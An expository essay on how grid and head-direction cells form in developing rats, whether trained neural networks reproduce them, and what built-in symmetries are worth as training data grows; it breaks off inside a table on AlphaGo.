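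### From a ring to a torus

Heading repeats after a full turn, but position doesn't, and a brain has a limited number of neurons to represent it. The brain handles this with grid cells, each of which fires in many places. Grid cells come in groups called grid modules, and all the cells in a module have the same firing pattern, shifted by different amounts. If a rat walks from one firing spot of a grid cell to the next, the whole module returns to its earlier activity.

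For a single module, position therefore wraps round in two directions, as in a video game where a character who leaves the right edge of the screen reappears on the left, and one who leaves the top reappears at the bottom. Joining the opposite edges of a flexible screen would produce a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus attractor is the two-dimensional version of the ring, and its bump can move in any direction across this surface.

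Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for the torus in three rats, using probes that could record hundreds of grid cells at once. They treated the cells' combined activity at each moment as a point in a many-dimensional space and studied the shape of the cloud these points formed. To find which holes in the cloud lasted longest, they replaced every point with a ball and gradually enlarged the balls. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. The activity of all six grid-cell modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open box.

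The torus was still there when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the grid patterns. It also appeared in five of the six modules during dreaming (REM) sleep and in four during deep sleep, when the rat was not moving and received little information about its surroundings. One would expect this if connections between the cells keep the activity on the torus. But this is indirect evidence about wiring, and in simulations from *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, networks with differently shaped attractors produced similar grid patterns.

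Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why shifted copies of one pattern are useful for path integration. With place cells, updating position is easy because the active cell and the animal's step determine which cell should fire next, but every position needs its own cell. Cells that each fire in several irregularly scattered places could represent more positions in combination, but the animal would need a separate update rule for every combination.

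Place cells would need 60 neurons to represent a corridor with 60 positions. Three grid modules with 3, 4 and 5 cells need only 12, because the combination of active cells doesn't repeat until the sixtieth step. If the cells in each module are numbered from 0, position 17 activates cells 2, 1 and 2. One step forward shifts the activity in each module to the next cell, or from the last cell back to the first, so position 18 activates cells 0, 2 and 3. The same rule works at every position, including those the animal has never visited. The circuit's wiring therefore contains the prior that a step of a given length and direction has the same effect everywhere, which is true in ordinary space.

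Rats also have cells that fire on a grid but only when the animal faces a certain way. In the attractor model, these cells act like the fly's shift neurons and push the bump across the torus. Dorrell and Whittington report that the connections between the two types of grid cell, estimated from the timing of their firing, match the shifted pattern the model requires. They consider the link between grid cells and path integration convincing. The eLife editors who published their review think the evidence is less definitive than the review suggests.

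### Spatial cells in young rats

In 2010, two groups recorded from rat pups at the age when they first explore outside the nest, about 16 days after birth. *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats* (Wills, Cacucci and colleagues, 2010) reported that head-direction cells were already adult-like. Place cells were present but still becoming more stable and precise, and stable grid firing came later. *Development of the Spatial Representation System in the Rat* (Langston, Ainge and colleagues, 2010) reported very similar results in the same issue of *Science*. Their agreement is good evidence that the findings are reliable, according to Discover's *yes we kant*, whose writer had never read two such similar papers.

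By that age the pups' eyes had opened, so vision could have helped to organise the cells. Two studies in 2015 used younger pups. In *Coherence among Head Direction Cells before Eye Opening in Rat Pups*, Bjerknes, Langston and colleagues (2015) recorded from day 11 onwards, three or four days before the eyelids open. The cells already responded to direction, but the direction each one preferred drifted during a recording and was completely different in the next. The preferred directions drifted together, so if one cell preferred a heading 90 degrees to the left of another's, it continued to do so, as one would expect if a single bump of activity were sliding round a ring.

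Tan, Bassett and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of the Head Direction System before Eye Opening*, also found head-direction cells at the youngest age they tested, day 12, and followed them through eye opening. In one region of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, the proportion of cells that responded to direction rose from 22% the day before the eyes opened to 48% the day they opened, and the signals became much more stable. To test whether the pups used landmarks, the researchers put them in a curtained arena with a single white card and moved the card to the opposite side. From the day after eye opening, the cells' preferred directions tended to rotate with the card.

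### Drift without landmarks

A ring attractor can have the right internal structure and still signal the wrong direction. Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, studied the cause of the drift by letting pups move between a box 62 cm wide and one 20 cm wide. On days 13 and 14, before the pups could see, their head-direction cells were fairly stable in the small box and unstable in the large one, but the cells fired in the same order in both boxes when a pup turned.

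The main fault was that the bump moved too little when the pup turned. The researchers used the cells' firing in the small box to work out what heading they represented in the large one, and found that the represented heading changed more slowly than the real one. If the bump moves 70 degrees for every 100 degrees of turning, then after one full turn it has moved only 252 degrees, and the pup's sense of direction is off by 108 degrees. The fault could lie in the signals from the inner ear's balance organs or in the way the ring adds them up.

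Random errors also accumulate. Tocker, Borodach and colleagues, in *Head-Direction drift in rat pups is consistent with an angular path-integration process*, compared the drift with a random walk, in which the typical error grows with the square root of time. A typical error of 10 degrees after one minute would become 20 degrees after four. An attractor can't remove such errors without an outside reference, because every heading on the ring is equally stable.

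Before their eyes opened, the pups seemed to get this reference from corners. In the large box, the drift was slower near a corner, and the cells were less stable in a round arena than in a square one of similar size. The pups may have felt the corners with their whiskers. At day 12, even the small box didn't stabilise the cells, but many pairs still fired in a coordinated way. This coordination appeared before vision and before any landmark the researchers tried could hold the signal steady. That is strong evidence against earlier theories, which assumed that the network learns its wiring from a distant visual landmark that also anchors it to the world.

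### Rats raised in a sphere

Grid cells mature later, which leaves more time for experience to shape them. Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023), in *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, tested whether these cells need experience of walls and corners. They raised rats for two to three months in opaque spheres, opaque cubes or large cages full of objects. They cleaned the cages in complete darkness, wearing night-vision goggles, so that the rats wouldn't see the room. Then they let the rats explore an open square box for the first time.

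Over the first three days in the larger of two test boxes, only 3 of 84 recorded cells in the sphere-raised rats met the criterion for grid cells, compared with 20 of 113 in the cube group and 28 of 123 in the group from the furnished cages. In the sphere group, 6 of 28 cells met it by day 7. Growing up without corners delayed the grids but didn't prevent them. The sphere group did not have significantly fewer head-direction cells. Four other rats grew up in spatially enriched surroundings and moved into spheres only as adults. They had no shortage of grid cells after more than ten weeks there, so earlier experience of rich surroundings seems to have a lasting effect.

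The delay may mean that the grid circuit was incomplete, or that it was working but not yet anchored to the new box. An unanchored pattern would shift from one minute to the next and blur the map of where each cell fired. The researchers favour this second explanation, partly because cells had localised firing fields in the home spheres. It is also known to be possible in adult animals. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports that in mice running on a wheel through a virtual corridor, the torus stayed intact while its alignment with the corridor shifted. The sphere experiment recorded too few cells to check for a torus, so it can't rule out an incomplete circuit.

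### A torus ten days after birth

In a 2026 preprint, *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues looked for the torus in much younger animals. They found traces of directional tuning in single cells 8 days after birth, ring-shaped activity by day 9 and torus-shaped activity by day 10, when a pup's eyes and ears are closed and it can't walk on four legs or explore. According to an abstract of Guardamagna's talk at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the early recordings came from sleeping pups, with up to about 1,000 cells recorded at once. From about day 15, as the pups began to explore, the activity gradually lined up with external landmarks, and the cells had stable firing fields by three weeks.

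If this result holds up, the internal map can exist before the animal can use it. The ring and the torus fix how cells fire relative to each other. Experience helps to fix which heading or place each firing pattern stands for, and keeps that assignment stable. A 10-day-old pup already has the ring and the torus, but the patterns on its torus don't yet stand for particular places.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythms in neural activity play a key role in whether the torus appears in the data. In the pups, it appeared just as activity in the region became less synchronised and inhibition increased. A change in rhythm may therefore have made an existing structure easier to detect, which would explain some of the apparent suddenness.

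### What might have taught the circuit

None of these recordings shows that the circuits form without any kind of learning. Pups can't explore at 10 days old, but they have been turning and moving for most of their lives.

| Days after birth | Senses and movement | Spatial activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Weak neural responses to rotation; pups start to pivot on the spot | No recordings |
| 7–10 | Responses to rotation largely adult-like; pups crawl | Traces of directional tuning, then rings, then tori |
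| 11–15 | Ears open, then eyes; walking begins | Head-direction cells drift together; landmarks begin to steady them |
| 16–21 | Pups leave the nest and explore | Place cells fire in the arena; grids become stable |

The 2014 review by Wills and colleagues suggests that activity in the nest may give pups important experience of space. They push towards the warm centre of the huddle, are shoved out by their siblings, and crawl round their mother to feed. Each turn stimulates the inner ear in a regular way, because a left turn followed by an equal right turn returns the head to its original direction. A learning circuit could in principle use such regularities to form a ring. The experiments rule out vision as the original training signal much more convincingly than they rule out movement.

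The brain could also supply its own training signal. Liu, Si and Herrmann (2026), in *A self-organizing developmental framework for the head direction ring attractor*, simulated 400 neurons with random connections. A neuron that had just fired was harder to activate again, so activity spread in repeating waves. A learning rule strengthened connections between neurons that were active close together in the wave, which produced a rough ring. Adding long-range inhibition turned the wave into a stable bump of activity. Visual input after eye opening only adjusted how far the bump moved for a given turn. This made the heading more accurate over short periods but did not stop long-term drift.

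The model shows that a ring doesn't need a detailed wiring plan, though its designers fixed some parts in advance, including the pattern of long-range inhibition. The model is also untested in the circuit it describes, which lies deep in the brain and is thought to generate the heading signal. The recordings of head-direction cells before eye opening come from regions that receive that signal.

If something like this happens in rats, the ring is innate in the sense that pups don't learn it from experience of the world. But a rule that changes connections according to activity would still have built it, and the same kind of rule might build very different circuits from other starting conditions. Specialised navigation circuits would then not need their own learning rule. To separate the possibilities, researchers could block signals from the inner ear from birth and see whether the ring still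 forms. If it did, the pup's own movements could hardly be guiding its formation, and spontaneous activity or genetically specified wiring would be the more likely explanation.

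## Whether a general learner can produce spatial cells

Researchers can retrain an artificial network with one ingredient removed, which is hard to do with a developing rat. They choose a general-purpose learning rule, a task and some built-in structure, train the network, and look at how its units fire. If place and grid cells appear in a network that started without navigation circuits, a general learner can produce specialised cells, which would weaken Gallistel's inference from specialised mechanisms to specialised learning. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on what the designers built in, because they can unintentionally include structure that produces these cells.

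### Networks trained to track position

Researchers usually use a recurrent network. At each step it receives a simulated animal's speed and direction, combines them with its own activity from the previous step, and outputs an estimate of position. They train it by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. Engineers use the same procedure for photographs, speech and text, so it is not specific to space.

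In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network to path-integrate and found units with grid-like firing. They also reported that an agent using these units took shortcuts to its goals. The result suggested that any good learner that has to track its position will discover grid cells. It is now mainly of historical interest, partly because of later doubts about the units. Dorrell and Whittington mention concerns that they were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Cueva and Wei did similar work, also in 2018, and their grids were often square rather than hexagonal.

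In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later trained networks whose firing rates, like those of real neurons, could not fall below zero. These networks developed clear hexagonal grids and fitted recorded neural activity significantly better than hand-designed models did.

### The code the network has to copy

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested whether the task itself was responsible for grid cells. They trained more than 3,500 networks to path-integrate, with settings biased towards producing grid cells. About 60% learned to encode position accurately, but only 7% of all the networks contained units that might count as grid-like. At least 88% of the networks that could track position therefore did so without grid cells.

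Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the output the designers asked for. Networks that gave plain coordinates never developed them. Neither did networks that had to reproduce place-cell activity in the shape of a Gaussian curve, which is strongest at one spot and fades with distance. Grid cells appeared only when each target place cell also had a trough of reduced activity around its peak, a shape designers make by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one.

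The trough matters because any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves of different lengths. In a Gaussian bump of width σ, a wave of length λ has a strength of e^(−2π²σ²/λ²). Subtracting a second bump twice as wide reduces this strength by e^(−8π²σ²/λ²). The table shows the result for σ = 12 cm.

| Wavelength | Strength in a plain bump | Strength in a bump with a trough |
|---|---|---|
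| 300 cm | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 150 cm | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 80 cm | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 40 cm | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 25 cm | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the target is a plain bump, longer waves are always stronger, so no particular spacing stands out. With the trough, waves of about 80 cm are strongest, and a network with limited capacity does best by representing those. If firing rates can't fall below zero, the best arrangement combines three sets of waves 60 degrees apart, which reinforce each other at the corners of equilateral triangles. The target width that the designers choose therefore sets the grid's spacing, so Schaeffer and colleagues don't accept the spacing as a prediction about the brain.

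They also found that the effect was fragile. Grid units appeared with a target width of 12 cm but not with 11 cm or 13 cm, and they disappeared when the target place cells varied slightly in shape. The networks also failed to produce several modules with different spacings, which a rat's brain has.

Sorscher and colleagues, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these simulations have to be read in light of their earlier theory. In that theory, hexagonal grids depend on nonnegative firing rates and on targets with a centre and a surround, so networks with other targets ought not to form them. This defends the theory well but doesn't answer the critics' main point, that a designer who trains a network only for path integration will usually not get grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction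 in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, repeated that trained networks almost always learn to path-integrate but almost never develop grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Dorrell and Whittington are less troubled by the narrow range of settings, since a brain could use the right ones. They object more to the target code, because real place cells look more like plain bumps. They also note that path integration aligns the grids in these models, although the hexagons come from the target code. Methods that only compress the same targets, without tracking movement, produce grids in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed in animals. Networks that must also path-integrate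 produce grids that all share one orientation.

Even the aligned grids may not track position. Dorrell and Whittington describe analyses in which trained networks could path-integrate without their grid units. The networks relied instead on units that fired in parallel bands, which used ring attractors to add up movement along two separate directions. In rats, however, cells that respond to both grid position and heading appear to shift the grid cells' activity. A network can therefore have cells that look like an animal's and still compute position in a different way.

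### Predicting the next observation

A better test of general-purpose learning would leave place cells out of the training target. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) did this in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* by training a network to predict what a simulated animal would sense next. Language models have a similar objective, which is to predict the next piece of text.

The simulated animal wanders around a square arena 220 cm wide. At every position it receives 1,024 sensory signals. Each signal varies smoothly across the floor, so neighbouring positions produce similar signals.

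1. The network receives the current signals, with about a fifth of them replaced by their average values. It also receives the animal's speed and how far it has just turned.
2. Half of the network's 2,048 neurons take in this input. The others hear only from neurons inside the network.
3. Each neuron keeps part of its previous activity, adds what it receives, and picks up random noise that grows with its firing rate.
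4. The network predicts the complete set of signals for the next step, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the truth.

The network never receives the animal's position. After training, Wang and colleagues counted 58 grid-like and 307 place-like units. To identify grids, they compared each unit's repeating pattern with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. A unit's score is the lower of its correlations at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest of its correlations at the other three angles, and units scoring above 0.3 counted as grid-like. With a threshold of 0.1, 542 units had grid-like patterns, including some that were distorted near the walls.

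They then changed parts of the design to see which ones mattered.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Each neuron may both excite and inhibit others | Grid-like units fall from 58 to 3 |
| Each neuron may learn a constant offset to its input | No grid-like units; place-like units remain |
| The network receives no motion signal | Both types still appear |
| Most of the sensory signals are missing | Place-like units dominate; grid-like patterns fail to form |

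The constraint in the first row is Dale's law, the principle that a neuron's outgoing connections in the brain are generally either all excitatory or all inhibitory. In the model, 80% of neurons are excitatory. Wang and colleagues think inhibition helps because a grid cell network must hold its state while the animal stands still and change it quickly when the animal moves. A learned offset can reduce neurons' activity without any inhibition, so the network no longer needs the feedback that produces the grids.

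The fall from 58 to 3 is less decisive than it looks, because the 58 came from a single network. Ten networks with different random starting points averaged 30.0 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.2, so 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the average. The number of place-like units hardly varied between these networks. The shape of the remaining patterns is better evidence that the constraint matters. Without it, units fired in irregular stripes and patches, as they had in an earlier version of the model that also lacked the constraint.

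Wang and colleagues attribute the two types of unit to two parts of the prediction problem. To fill in missing signals, the network must settle on the pattern for one place, which favours units that fire in one place. To predict the next signals, it must shift its state by the right amount for each movement, which favours grids. The network could do this without a motion signal because changes in its sensory input showed how the animal was moving.

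The model also reproduces some findings from animals. When walls turned the arena into a hairpin maze, the grids broke into pieces, as they do in rats. During training, place-like units appeared before grid-like ones, the same order in which stable firing appears in single cells of young rats. The preprint that found a torus in 10-day-old pups is harder to reconcile with the model, because those pups could not yet explore and the network acquires its grids by exploring.

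### Which parts are general

The model's learning rule and objective are general. A network could use them to predict sounds or words as easily as the view from the next step. The model's priors are in its neurons and in the simulated world. Firing rates can't be negative, each neuron either excites or inhibits others (Dale's law), offsets are fixed at zero, and noise grows with activity. None of these assumptions about neurons is specific to space, and Dale's law also applies in brain regions not involved in navigation.

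The smooth sensory signals come closer to building in the answer, because they guarantee that nearby places resemble each other. But this smoothness belongs to the environment rather than the learner, and real environments are roughly smooth too. The designers also chose which neurons would receive input directly. Grid-like units appeared at every proportion they tried, though there were only 12 when three-quarters of the neurons received direct input.

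Dale's law is an assumption about neurons in general, whereas putting a trough around every place cell is an assumption about the navigation system that more or less specifies the spacing of the grids in advance. If the result holds up, one learning rule could produce spatial cells in one part of the brain and other kinds of cell elsewhere, depending on what each part has to predict. The specialised circuit would then be a product of general-purpose learning, which is hard to reconcile with Gallistel's argument.

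The evidence doesn't go that far yet. The model produced only one grid module, and backpropagation may change connections much faster than real synapses can. To keep training stable, Wang and colleagues gently pulled the total strength of each neuron's outgoing connections back towards its starting value. Without this, the grids faded over long training runs, and errors could grow without limit after a move to a new room.

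### Spatial cells in networks that recognise objects

Spatial cells may even arise without any navigation task. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love showed pictures of a virtual laboratory to networks that other researchers had trained to name objects in photographs. The pictures covered 24 views from each of 289 positions. They then fitted a linear decoder, which estimates position as a weighted sum of the units' activity, to a sample of the positions and tested it on the rest.

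The decoder estimated position, heading and the distance to the nearest wall far better than chance. Many units met published criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells. The same was true of untrained networks with random connections. A random network still turns similar pictures into similar activity, and among thousands of units some will happen to respond most strongly to the views from one part of a room.

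Luo, Mok and Love also removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and refitted the decoder. Performance hardly changed, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units the decoder relied on most reduced performance more, but decoding remained possible even after many were removed. They concluded that spatial cells arise in any sufficiently complex system, and that sorting neurons into types such as "place cell" is a poor way to understand navigation.

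The three eLife reviewers found the idea interesting but thought the conclusion went too far. One noted that rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a network that depends on pictures would lose its tuning. Another asked about grid cells, which the analysis left out. The third argued that the units would not meet the standards neuroscientists apply to real cells. Most of the tuned units also depended on heading, so a supposed border cell might only be responding to a wall seen from one angle. When a landmark moves, the preferred directions of real head-direction cells all rotate by the same amount, even in cells that prefer directions facing away from the landmark. The same reviewer added that decoding position is not the same as navigating. A proper test would have a network find its way somewhere and then remove its spatial units.

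In a provisional reply, Luo, Mok and Love said they were offering a null hypothesis rather than a model of the brain. They argued that anyone who claims a special role for a new cell type should first show that the cell does more than a unit in a random network. They promised further tests in different environments and with images blurred to match rodent vision more closely.

This null hypothesis weakens the claim that a cell must belong to a navigation system because it fires in one place, but it explains the evidence from groups of cells poorly. Separate detectors for views would not drift together in pups whose eyes are still closed, or keep their activity on a torus during sleep. The finding that spatial units are superfluous is also limited, because the decoder receives a new picture for every estimate and never has to update a position from movement alone, as a desert ant does on its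 way home.

### The same cells away from space

If the brain's spatial cells come from a more general mechanism, they should also respond to things other than places. In 2017, Aronov and colleagues tested this by training rats to use a joystick that raised the pitch of a tone, and to let go when the pitch reached a target range. Neurons in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches as the tone rose. Some of these neurons also acted as place cells or grid cells when the rats moved around.

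In 2016, Constantinescu and colleagues reported a related result in humans. People learned to associate symbols with cartoon birds that differed in neck and leg length. Each bird corresponds to a point on a chart of neck length against leg length, and gradually changing the bird's proportions moves the point across the chart. If grid cells represent the chart, brain activity should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement θ turns through a full circle, roughly as cos 6(θ − φ), where φ is the orientation of the grid. Brain scans showed this pattern in the entorhinal cortex and several other regions. The evidence is indirect, because a scan averages over very many neurons and can't show the firing of a single grid cell.

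These experiments count against the idea that the circuit handles only physical space. They don't show that it can learn every kind of information, since pitch and leg length both vary continuously and both tasks involved changing them gradually. Training in adulthood might also have repurposed a circuit that evolved for navigation, much as learning to read seems to repurpose a region that already analysed shapes. Either way, Gallistel's comparison with sense organs fits these cells poorly.

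### What grid cells would be good for

In a normative theory, researchers derive the firing pattern that would best do a given job and compare it with the pattern in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington argue that normative theories of grid cells, despite years of dispute, largely share three requirements: the code must represent position precisely, support path integration, and respect biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates.

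The path-integration requirement is g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)·g(x), where g(x) is the activity at position x and W(Δx) is a set of connection strengths for a step Δx. For a given step, the same W has to work at every x. This formalizes the rule that advanced each module of the corridor code by one cell, wherever the animal was.

The cells in a module have grids that are shifted copies of one another, so two positions that produce the same response in one cell produce the same response in every other. Rotating or stretching the grids by different amounts would normally make the code more precise, but the simple update rule would no longer work. Dorrell and Whittington therefore regard the shifted copies as a sign that the code exists for path integration.

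The number of modules depends on how the theory measures precision. Under a linear measure, a code's score keeps improving as it further separates positions that are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear measure that Dorrell and Whittington prefer gives two positions a penalty of e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between their activity patterns and σ now sets how large a difference is enough. Increasing d from 3σ to 4σ lowers the penalty by only 0.01, while increasing it from 0.5σ to σ lowers it by 0.28. The best code therefore mainly separates positions that are easy to confuse, which it can do by using cells in combination. In their simulations with few neurons, the optimal codes were as follows.

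| Measure of precision | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells that each fire in several scattered places | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells were best in every case. Grid cells are therefore a solution for a brain that has to track position with limited resources. Under the theory, either natural selection or learning could produce this solution, so the circuit could be present before experience or built by a general learner.

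No model yet covers everything. Those that produce several modules lack the cells that respond to both grid position and heading, and those with a more standard recurrent design update position differently from the brain. The experimental support is also open to dispute. Dorrell and Whittington's best evidence comes from mice in which researchers removed one kind of receptor from the regions around the hippocampus. This disrupted the grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and made the mice worse at tasks that depend on path integration.

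Their reviewers were not convinced that this settles the matter. One wrote that grid cells might reflect the result of path integration rather than carry it out, or might have several functions. Another pointed out that path integration is hard to isolate in rodent experiments, and that grids become irregular in large or three-dimensional spaces, although animals can still track their position there to some extent. Real grids within a module also differ slightly in spacing and orientation, so the theory's perfect shifted copies are an idealisation. These differences could help to encode local details of a place. The second reviewer suggested that several modules might need a different explanation, rather than another requirement in the same theory.

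In their reply, Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the experimental evidence. They still think path integration is the simplest explanation, because the experiments, the circuit models and the normative theories all support it.

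## What built-in structure is worth as data grows

A circuit that updates position by the same rule everywhere, as grid cells seem to, doesn't have to learn what a step does at each new spot. Engineers can similarly reduce what an artificial network must learn by building in a symmetry, a change to the input that leaves the right answer the same or alters it in a known way.

The board game Go has 8 symmetries. Turning the board to any of four orientations, with or without a mirror reflection, leaves the game unchanged. If x is a position and g is one of these symmetries, a network f that estimates who is winning should give f(g·x) = f(x). A network that picks the next move should give f(g·x) = g·f(x), because the best move rotates or reflects with the board. This second property is called equivariance.

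A miniature 3×3 board, where each point is empty, black or white, has 3⁹, or 19,683, patterns. A learner that memorises each pattern needs an example of every one. A learner that treats a pattern's 8 rotations and reflections as the same needs only 2,862 examples. The reduction is a little less than eightfold because some patterns, such as the empty board, look the same when rotated or reflected.

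More training data cannot correct a wrong symmetry built into a network. If designers make a network treat every picture and its mirror image alike, it has to give the same answer for a "turn left" arrow and a "turn right" arrow. When the two signs are equally common, the network can get at most half of them right, however many it sees in training.

The table shows both effects with invented numbers. Suppose an unconstrained network has an error of 800/n after n examples, and a correct symmetry reduces this to 100/n. A wrong symmetry gives the same reduction but adds a 5% error that more data cannot remove.

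| Examples | No symmetry | Correct symmetry | Wrong symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 14,000 | 5.7% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| 80,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

With 2,000 examples, even a model with the wrong symmetry built in performs much better than one with none, but past 14,000 examples it performs worse. A team that tests its design early, on little data, can therefore choose structure that hurts performance once it has more data.

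### Letting the network learn the symmetry

Image recognition is the best-known case of data replacing built-in structure. A convolutional network is designed on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, assumes much less about space. It cuts the picture into patches and learns which ones should influence each other. It did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but slightly better after training on about 300 million.

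That comparison involved two quite different designs. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, isolated the effect of symmetry more carefully. They simulated rigid objects that fall and collide, and trained networks to predict each object's next position from its positions at two earlier moments. The physics stays the same if the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, is moved or rotated. They compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a transformer whose predictions rotate, shift and reflect exactly as its input does.

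The researchers first held computation fixed and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant network was far more accurate. The standard network caught up when the researchers used data augmentation, randomly rotating and shifting the training scenes on each pass, but it needed thousands of passes through the data.

They then gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the computation, C, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Even with this much data, the equivariant network's error was about half the standard network's at every budget. The fitted error curves were 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard network and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one. By its fitted curve, the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error and roughly match the equivariant network.

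The ratio between the two curves falls from about 2.3 to 1.8 over this range, and if both trends continued unchanged, the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the gap may not be closing at all, and an extrapolation across eight orders of magnitude is unreliable.

The practical benefit may be smaller, because Brehmer and colleagues counted operations in an idealised way, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Equivariant networks use many small operations that current hardware handles less efficiently, and a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a thirteenfold reduction in operations. This may partly explain why some prominent systems do not build in equivariance. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, uses a non-equivariant network with data augmentation, although protein structure has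 the same symmetries.

The standard transformer in this experiment also had built-in structure. Like the other network, it ignored the order in which the parts of a scene were listed and moved each object as a rigid whole. Enforcing rigidity improved accuracy substantially in early tests. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding one more correct prior to a network that already had several.

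Later work suggests that augmentation substitutes for built-in structure less completely than it did here. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks on pictures in which each object changed size separately. Training on such pictures made the networks more consistent, but not reliably consistent, even with an extra penalty for inconsistency. Designers can also build in approximate symmetry. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) describes networks whose departure from exact symmetry can be adjusted. It measures this departure by how far f(g·x) is from g·f(x), relative to the size of the input and the network's weights.

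*Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) reports a trade-off that bears more directly on safety, in networks that learn to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. A network built to respect changes of scale did somewhat worse overall than an unconstrained one on the family of problems used in training, but better on modified problems. The researchers suspect that the unconstrained network had learned the typical scale of its training problems, which helped until the scale changed. A test on familiar data would therefore have favoured the network that coped worse with distribution shift.

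### Sutton's case against building in knowledge

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, then stops helping, and finally gets in the way. His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually win. He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In the 1970s, speech recognition researchers built facts about words and the human vocal tract into their systems, but statistical methods with much less built-in knowledge of speech outperformed them.

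Sutton names search and learning as two general methods that keep improving with more computation. He says designers should build in only methods like these, and he warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries. Yet he also says modern vision systems use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". These are ideas about space and symmetry, so either his rule has exceptions or it is about how much to build in.

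His argument is strongest where computation can produce the data. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. More computation doesn't produce more recordings of real children running into the road from behind vans. A simulator can generate such scenes, but its designers have to decide how the children behave, which puts human knowledge back into the system.

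### Zador's genome arithmetic

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning algorithms explain little of it. He noted that a colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt. He also cited deer mice, whose burrows differ between closely related species. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

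But a genome can't list every connection in a large brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, which hold less than 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador says the genome is at least a million times too small. His figures make it roughly 600,000 times too small, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

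Zador concludes that the genome, which is too small to specify every connection in the brain, must contain compact rules for wiring it. He calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be useful, because short rules are more likely to work in new situations. Cannell used the same mismatch between genome and brain to argue for learning. The numbers fit both views, since a short rule can wire a huge circuit, which can then store a lot of experience.

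Zador also compares training a network to evolution and learning combined. An animal starts life with the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network usually starts from random connections. If he is right, it is less surprising that networks need so much data, and engineers could reduce that need by finding better starting structures. Sutton could accept much of this if an automated search found those structures, since he objects to people building in what they think they know.

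### What stayed in AlphaZero

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI researchers routinely overlook the structure in their own systems. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) describes cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. Marcus tested this description on the Go programs of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had announced that AlphaGo Zero learned "without human knowledge".

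The program had no human games to learn from, but Marcus points out that its designers had given it the rules of Go, convolution, the board's symmetries and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and replies, focuses mostly on promising ones, and averages the results. DeepMind removed some of this structure in later programs.

| Program | Human games | Board symmetries | Rules used in search | Tree search | Convolution |
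|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
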